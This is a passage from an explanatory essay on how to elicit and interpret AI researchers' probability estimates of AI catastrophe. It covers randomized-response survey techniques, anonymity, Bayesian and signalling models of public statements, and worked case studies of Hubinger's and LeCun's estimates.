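People may find this method easier to follow than tossing coins, and nobody has to answer the reverse of the question the organizers care about. But the harmless statements add a lot of noise. With 250 people in each group, and individual totals that typically differ from the average by about one, the standard error is roughly nine percentage points. An estimate of 30% would then be consistent with a true share from about 12% to 48%. Anyone who agrees with all five statements also loses the protection, because a total of five reveals every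 answer.

Both techniques estimate the share of a group whose p(doom) is above one threshold, but not any individual's p(doom). To learn how many researchers are above 1%, 10% and 50%, the organizers would have to ask a separate group about each figure, which would make every estimate less precise.

### Distrust, confusion and people who want to move the result

These protections work only if people understand them, believe in them and follow the instructions. Höglinger and Jann (2018) tested this in *More is not always better* with more than 6,000 people recruited online. In one game, players privately predicted the roll of a die and won $2 if they said they had been right. One in six should have been right by chance, and the researchers calculated from the surplus of winners that about a quarter of the players had cheated.

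They then asked the players, by one of four randomly assigned methods, whether they had been honest. Only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly. Two kinds of randomized response did little or no better. In a third, the *crosswise model*, people get a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February, and say only whether their two answers are the same. With this method, nearly 30% of the cheaters admitted cheating, but so did about 11% of the honest players, presumably because they were confused or careless.

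The crosswise model gave the most accurate total for that game, but partly because false confessions offset some of the missing true ones. In a second game, where cheating was rare because the researchers could trace it, the model overstated the share of cheaters by about eight percentage points. Höglinger and Jann conclude that none of the techniques outperformed direct questions overall. An earlier review, which mostly covered paper and face-to-face surveys, found that randomized response helped on average, but the results varied widely.

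This matters to anyone who treats a higher figure as more honest. Suppose 5% of AI researchers have estimates above 50%, and a tenth of respondents to a Warner survey answer at random. The survey would report about 9.5%, and a reader might conclude that half of the very worried researchers had been hiding their estimates. AI researchers understand probability better than most people, so fewer of them should be confused. But they may also be quicker to suspect that a website is recording which question it showed them, which is a good reason to let them use their own coins.

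These techniques are also least precise in small teams, whose members would be easiest to identify and may most need protection. If all 40 members of a frontier lab's safety team answered a direct question, the result would have no sampling error. With Warner's method, the coin tosses alone would leave a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and a list experiment would be less precise still.

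Protection also doesn't stop people from answering falsely to influence the headline. A researcher who hopes for regulation might say "yes" whatever her estimate, and one who fears it might say "no". Randomized response makes this worse, because correcting for the coin tosses doubles the effect of every false answer. If 5% of the 500 respondents in the earlier example decided to say "yes" regardless of the coins, the estimate would rise from 30% to 36%. With a direct question, the same people could raise it only to 33.5%.

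Survey organizers can reduce the temptation to answer strategically by limiting what they publish. AIWI tells lab employees that it will not compare or rank companies, so they can't use their answers to make their employer look good or bad. This is harder for a survey meant to show the public how likely researchers think catastrophe is, because its organizers have to publish the estimate that respondents may want to influence.

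### Anonymity against accountability

Anonymity removes the fear of ridicule or dismissal, but also some of the reasons to answer with care. An anonymous researcher never has to explain an estimate, defend it to a colleague or say later why it changed. Readers learned that Christiano's 15% estimate for takeover by human-built systems assumed an effort to prevent it, but they could ask him about it only because he had published it under his own name.

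The forecasting experiment by Karger and colleagues gives some evidence that accountability improves accuracy. People who knew that nobody would score their forecasts did worse than people competing for a prize. Respondents to an anonymous survey with a flat payment are in much the same position as the first group. The competing forecasters were judged on accuracy, but a researcher who gives an estimate in public answers to employers, colleagues and strangers online, who may punish an unpopular estimate whether or not it is right. That kind of accountability can make her more careful about her reasons but less candid about her conclusion.

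A confidential survey is a reasonable compromise. The organizers know who each respondent is but publish no names, so they can confirm where respondents work, ask what assumptions they made in their estimates, and ask the same person again a year later. Respondents have to trust the organizers, and an employee with a lot to lose might not. AIWI partly addresses this by storing answers separately from any contact details respondents choose to leave.

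An experiment could measure how much candor anonymity adds. Organizers could randomly assign researchers to give an estimate under their names, confidentially or anonymously. If the named group's median was 5% and the anonymous group's was 12%, publicity would seem to lower the estimates. But anonymous respondents might also answer less carefully, which could produce a similar gap. Every group should therefore also answer a question of comparable difficulty that carries no social risk, such as the chance of a very large volcanic eruption this century. If the anonymous answers to that question were also higher, fear would be a poor explanation for the gap. Organizers would also have to count refusals, because the researchers with the most to hide would probably be the least willing to join the named group.

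## Working back from a statement to a range of belief

Readers usually have only an interview, a post or a signature from a researcher, along with some knowledge of the researcher's job. They can estimate how likely people with different private beliefs would be to make the same statement in that job, and use those estimates to narrow down what the researcher probably believes.

### Bayes' rule and two made-up cases

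Bayes' rule is a formula for revising beliefs when new evidence arrives. For a public statement it takes this form:

P(credence | statement) ∝ P(credence) × P(statement | credence and incentives)

The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(credence) is the *prior*, the probability the reader assigned to that credence before the researcher spoke. The last term is the *likelihood*, the chance that someone with that credence and those incentives would say what the researcher said. The reader multiplies the two for each possible credence, then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

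Suppose a reader considers only three credences in existential catastrophe, 1%, 10% and 50%, and starts with probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15% that a lab researcher holds each of them. (This prior is roughly in line with the 2023 ESPAI.)

One lab employee tells a reporter that her company has the risks under control. Many worried people in her job would say the same, out of loyalty, caution or hope. Another employee resigns, gives up valuable shares and warns that AI could kill everyone. Few people would do that even if they thought catastrophe was likely, and hardly anyone would if they put the chance at 1%.

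| Private credence | Prior | Likelihood of the reassurance | After the reassurance | Likelihood of the costly warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.8 | 60% | 0.005 | 3% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.6 | 31% | 0.1 | 42% |
| 50% | 15% | 0.4 | 9% | 0.3 | 55% |

For the reassurance, the three products are 0.40, 0.21 and 0.06, which add up to 0.67. Dividing 0.40 by 0.67 gives about 60%. The results describe the reader's uncertainty about what a researcher believes, not the chance of catastrophe.

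The reassurance is weak evidence because a calm employee is only twice as likely to give it as a very worried one. Resigning and warning is much stronger evidence because a very worried employee is 60 times as likely to do it as a calm one. The rarity of such resignations is no reason to discount them, since the answer depends only on the ratios and would be the same if all three likelihoods for the warning were ten times smaller.

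If the same person gave the reassurance and later resigned with the warning, and her belief did not change, the reader would multiply the prior by both likelihoods, which gives 5%, 51% and 44%. The old interview hardly offsets the resignation. Five such interviews would not count five times as much as one, because the same pressure from her employer could explain them all.

### How much the answer depends on the likelihoods

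Nobody can look these likelihoods up, so a careful reader tries several.

| Situation | Likelihoods at 1%, 10% and 50% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every employee gives the same reassurance, whatever they believe | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 50%, 35%, 15% |
| Employees say what they think | 0.8, 0.3, 0.02 | 79%, 21%, under 1% |
| A few more calm people also resign and warn | 0.02, 0.1, 0.3 | 11%, 39%, 50% |
| Warnings cost little and win praise | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 30%, 42%, 27% |

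How much a reassurance reveals about a researcher's private estimate depends on how freely people at their lab speak. If every employee gives the same reassurance whatever they believe, the reader learns nothing from hearing it. At a lab where people speak freely, the same words make it very unlikely that the speaker puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%.

The likelihood that a calm person would resign and warn is the hardest to guess, and it has a large effect. If it is 0.02 instead of 0.005, 20 calm employees in 1,000 would resign and warn instead of five, a difference no outsider could detect. That change raises the probability that the speaker is calm from 3% to 11%, so she is still very probably worried, but no longer almost certainly so.

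The result also depends on the prior. A reader who started at 80%, 15% and 5%, and used the original likelihoods for the costly warning, would end at 12%, 44% and 44%. Two reasonable people can therefore hear of the same resignation and disagree about whether the speaker's credence is nearer 10% or 50%, though neither should still think it is probably 1%.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists have worked out how much information a statement can carry when the speaker has something to gain. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed *cheap talk*, meaning statements that a speaker can make without penalty and that nobody can check. In their model, a speaker knows something that a listener needs to know, but the two want somewhat different things.

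Suppose a researcher's evidence justifies some level of public caution about AI, from 0 to 1, and the public initially thinks every level equally likely. She wants people to be 0.1 more cautious than that, perhaps because she thinks they react too slowly. If the public took her numbers literally, she would add 0.1 to each. People who understood this would subtract 0.1, so she would add more, and her exact numbers would soon be uninformative.

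She can still communicate roughly. In the most informative stable arrangement, she says "low" when the right value is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The public responds to "low" with a caution of 0.15, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3, and to "high" with 0.65. If the right value is exactly 0.3, she wants the public's caution to be 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so she gains nothing by switching words.

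If the difference in aims were smaller, at 0.01, she could use up to seven distinct messages, but at 0.25 or more, nothing she said would carry any information. The same limits apply in reverse to an executive who wants the public to be calmer than the evidence justifies. At a difference of 0.1, his "low" would cover everything up to 0.7.

The model assumes that the public knows exactly how far the speaker's aims differ from its own. Real audiences have to guess, and researchers also talk to colleagues who may remember an exaggeration for years. But the model's result fits some estimates. Hinton has kept saying "10 to 20%" while the event he was estimating changed, so the figure is more like the word "high" than a measurement.

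### Costly signals and statements against interest

A statement is better evidence of what someone believes when making it requires a sacrifice, but only if the sacrifice is harder to justify for someone who doesn't hold the belief. Michael Spence made this point about education in 1973. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the courses taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find degrees harder to get.

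Resigning and giving up $1 million in shares costs a calm researcher as much as a worried one, but they get different things for it. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% may believe she is leaving work that could kill her family, while one who puts it at 1% would be wasting the money unless she also wanted fame, a book contract or a way out of a job she disliked. A reader should look for those other benefits before treating a resignation as proof of belief.

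A *statement against interest*, one likely to harm the speaker's finances, status or influence, is credible for the same reason. American courts generally exclude evidence of what an absent person said, but they make an exception if the remark was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

People who study AI risk can speak against their interests by expressing doubt. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that studied threats to humanity's survival. He wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence*, an influential 2014 book on AI risk, "very compelling". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute, had written the book, so it is hard to see what Garfinkel gained by saying this.

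Garfinkel still called AI safety and AI governance high-priority research areas, so it would be a mistake to conclude that he thought AI was safe. 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports that he saw plausible ways for such work to help and thought too few people were doing it. A statement against interest is good evidence for the claim it contains, but his claim was about one argument, not the total risk.

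### When silence is informative

In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom showed that silence can reveal a lot when disclosure is free and anyone can check it. Suppose three labs each hold an anonymous staff poll, and the shares of very worried staff are 10%, 50% and 60%. Each lab wants to look as calm as possible, and the public knows that all three polls exist. If no lab publishes, people will assume the average, 40%, for each, so the lab at 10% gains by publishing. People then assume an average of 55% for the other two, so the lab at 50% publishes too. The last lab can stay quiet, but everyone can work out that its figure is the highest.

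This reasoning fails for most individual researchers. Nobody can check a researcher's private estimate, many researchers have never formed one, and speaking publicly has drawbacks that don't depend on whether the statement is true.

Suppose the chance of speaking publicly is 2% for researchers who put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, 8% for those at 10%, and 60% for those at 50%. Silence then lowers the probability that a researcher is in the 50% group from 15% to 7%. But if speaking is so risky that only 5% of that group do it, along with 1% of the 1% group and 2% of the 10% group, silence lowers the probability only to 14.5%. The silence of a lab employee with a strict contract is therefore almost no evidence of what they believe.

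Refusing to answer a direct question is somewhat more revealing than never raising the subject, though the reason can be innocent. In July 2020 an interviewer asked Hubinger for a public forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. According to the Future of Life Institute's transcript, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, he was unsure whether he was willing to commit to one, then said it could take as little as five years or as long as 70. He seems to have been reluctant because he did not know, not because he was hiding a date.

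### Words and bounds

Many statements contain no number, and people interpret the same words very differently. In 1951 an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. He asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

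David Budescu and colleagues found a more regular pattern in 2009, when they gave Americans sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel. The panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Readers took both phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than that, even with the definitions available. Budescu's team later found the same tendency in 24 countries, and that printing the numbers beside the words reduced it. A reader of AI news may therefore think a skeptic's "very unlikely" means a higher probability than the skeptic intended, and a pessimist's "very likely" a lower one.

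Researchers' words are a better guide to whether they are worried than to how worried they are. Suppose researchers at 10% and at 50% each have a 0.6 probability of saying "a serious risk", and those at 1% have a 0.1 probability. Starting from the same prior as before, a researcher who says it has a 14% chance of being at 1%, a 60% chance of being at 10% and a 26% chance of being at 50%. A credence of 1% is now unlikely, but the odds between 10% and 50% have not changed.

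*Bounds*, such as "over 10%" and "below 1%", only exclude some values. "Over 10%" is literally true of someone whose estimate is 11% and of someone whose estimate is 90%. In ordinary conversation people give the strongest bound they can, so a person at 60% would normally say "more likely than not". But a speaker may pick a low bound because it is enough to make the point, or because it is the highest figure that seems safe to say.

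Suppose Hubinger's credence that AI will kill everyone within a decade is equally likely to be 12%, 30% or 60%. If the probability that he would say "over 10%" is 0.5 with the first credence, 0.25 with the second and 0.05 with the third, then his saying it changes their probabilities to 63%, 31% and 6%. If he picked 10% only because it is alarming enough, he would be equally likely to say it with any of the three, and each would stay at one in three.

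### Evan Hubinger's estimates from 2020 to 2026

Hubinger's earlier statements help to interpret that bound, but only two of the four below are in his own words.

| When | Estimate | Who worded it | Event and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | "on the pessimistic side" | Hubinger | Humanity's prospects, no deadline |
| June 2021 | Over 50% | His interviewer | Extinction due to advanced AI, no deadline |
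| About 2022 | 80% | Someone else, in a later forum comment | Not stated |
| September 2026 | Over 10% | Hubinger | AI kills all humans within ten years |

In 2020 Hubinger told the Future of Life Institute that it seemed "quite likely" that researchers would not be equipped to solve the hardest safety problems in time. The 2021 figure comes from *The Inner Alignment Problem* (Harris, 2021), a written summary of a podcast conversation, which also reports that Hubinger stressed how uncertain he was. The 80% estimate is the weakest evidence of the four because it reached the forum secondhand, about a year after he supposedly held it.

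Hubinger's figures of 80% in 2021 and "over 10%" in 2026 don't show that his worry fell, because the first had no deadline, while the second covers a single decade and is only a lower bound. Suppose that in 2021 he gave superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it arrived. His estimate for that decade would have been 10%. If by 2026 he had raised the chance of arrival within ten years to 60% and kept the 50%, his new estimate would be 30%. If he had also become much more hopeful about alignment and lowered the 50% to 20%, it would be 12%. He could truthfully have written "over 10%" in either case.

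The record is much better evidence of sincerity than of a trend. Hubinger was already pessimistic at MIRI, years before he worked at a company preparing to sell shares. MIRI was unusually pessimistic, so a high estimate would have been easier to state there than at most organizations.

His 2026 post did him less harm than it might have elsewhere. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, and his post came right after a colleague's. He still drew criticism. The technologist Bryan Cantrill wrote that spreading this kind of fear is irresponsible, and Gold endorsed his response. He was probably hurt most by admitting that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, that is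 the work he is responsible for.

News reports altered the post in ways that would change a reader's inference:

- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "over" from the headline and added the condition "without proper safeguards" in the summary. Hubinger's sentence had no such condition, so his figure presumably allows for whatever safeguards he expects.
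- Briefly News' *Shut It Down* (2026) called him a former employee. Someone who has already left has less to lose by speaking, so this mistake would make his statement look cheaper than it was.
- Axios wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, which would also be true of someone with a credence of one in a million.

Hubinger also described the risk from current models as "low", according to a BBC report carried by Nairobi Law Monthly. He was worried about future systems that might improve themselves. A reader who saw only the word "low" could easily conclude that he was unworried.

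### A procedure for reading a statement

These steps work for any researcher, worried or not.

1. **Fix the event and the date.** AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* reports that an anonymous alignment researcher at a major lab gave a 25% chance of extinction by 2100, but an 85% chance of permanent human disempowerment. A list with room for one number would misrepresent this person whichever it chose.
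2. **Find the original words.** Look for a recording, a transcript or the post itself, and check for conditions and bounds that a headline may have dropped.
3. **Separate the speaker's own view from the adjusted one.** Hinton gave METR one number of each kind, but most people don't say which they are giving.
4. **List the incentives in both directions.** Include money, loyalty, the respect of colleagues and the policies the speaker wants. Then guess how likely people with low, middling and high credences would be to make this statement.
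5. **Compare audiences and years.** A view that stays the same in front of investors, senators and colleagues is more likely to be sincere. A change over time may reflect new evidence.
6. **Look for costly conduct.** Resignations, career changes and large bets can all count, as long as someone with a different belief would have been less likely to do the same.
7. **Look for private records.** Emails that come out in lawsuits, anonymous interviews and old transcripts can all help. People also perform for private audiences, so none of these is a direct view of a belief.
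8. **Report a range.** State the event, the date and how confident you are. If the speaker gave a range, keep it, as AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence* does with the 1 to 10% that Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives for extinction by 2100.

The table applies the procedure to Hubinger and LeCun.

| Step | Hubinger | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
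| Event and date | AI kills all humans by 2036 | AI takeover or extinction, usually undated |
| Original words | "I personally think it is >10%" | A comment cited as "below 1%", and a comparison with nuclear war |
| Own or adjusted view | Probably his own | Probably his own |
| Incentives | Job and shares favor tact, while worried colleagues favor candor | Company and public quarrels favor certainty |
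| Audiences and years | Pessimistic since at least 2020 | Dismissive since at least 2019, under two employers |
| Costly conduct | Criticized his own lab's progress, but kept his job there | Criticized LLMs while at Meta, which is evidence about methods and not about risk |
| Private records | None known | None known |
| Likely range | 10 to 35% | 0.01 to 1% this century |

The bottom of Hubinger's range comes from his own words, and the top rests on the judgment that someone well above 35% would probably have chosen a stronger bound. There is perhaps a one in five chance that his credence lies outside the range. If the question were instead whether humanity will ever go extinct or permanently lose control because of AI, his range would have to be much wider, perhaps 20 to 80%, because his last known statement about an event with no deadline is years old.

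LeCun's range leaves out zero because nothing he has said requires an estimate of zero. He apparently gives almost no weight to the views of the two researchers who shared his Turing Award. Giving just 5% of the weight to a colleague's estimate of 20% would add one percentage point to his own estimate and take it above his stated bound.

The two ranges do not overlap, even though LeCun's covers a much longer period. Hubinger and LeCun really do disagree, because tact or bravado could not plausibly explain a gap this large.

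### Guessing at motives, and using old estimates

The fourth step is easy to abuse. Two readers might share the original prior and hear a researcher first reassure the public and later resign with a warning. The first reader assumes she gave the reassurance freely and dismisses the warning as marketing. The second takes the warning seriously and assumes that the company dictated the reassurance. Each discards half of the evidence because of an assumption about motives. With the likelihoods used earlier, the first reader concludes that there is a 79% chance the researcher's credence is 1%, and the second that there is a 55% chance it is 50%.

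A motive weakens a statement as evidence of belief only to the extent that it would have led someone with a different belief to say the same thing. One check is to ask what you would have concluded if the person had said the opposite. Suppose a critic attributes LeCun's calm to his company's interests, but would have attributed a warning from him to a desire for attention. That critic has learned nothing about LeCun's belief from his statement and should go back to the prior. Dismissing the statement doesn't support the view that LeCun is secretly worried. The same applies to someone who would have dismissed Hubinger as a salesman if he had warned of catastrophe and as a company man if he had not.

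Old estimates need a different kind of adjustment. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power, and called the figure "highly-unstable". By May 2022 he had raised it to over 10%, so anyone who quoted the original number that summer was giving half his current estimate or less.

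A simple way to allow for this is to mix the old conclusion with the prior. Suppose someone made the costly warning in the first table five years ago, and there is a 50% chance that their views have since changed so much that the warning is no longer evidence of them. The probabilities then move back toward the prior, from 3%, 42% and 55% to about 27%, 39% and 35%. The prior should also be current, since AI researchers in general may have become more or less worried in the meantime. Garfinkel's doubts of 2020 are good evidence of what he believed two years before ChatGPT, but someone would have to ask him again to find out what he believes now.
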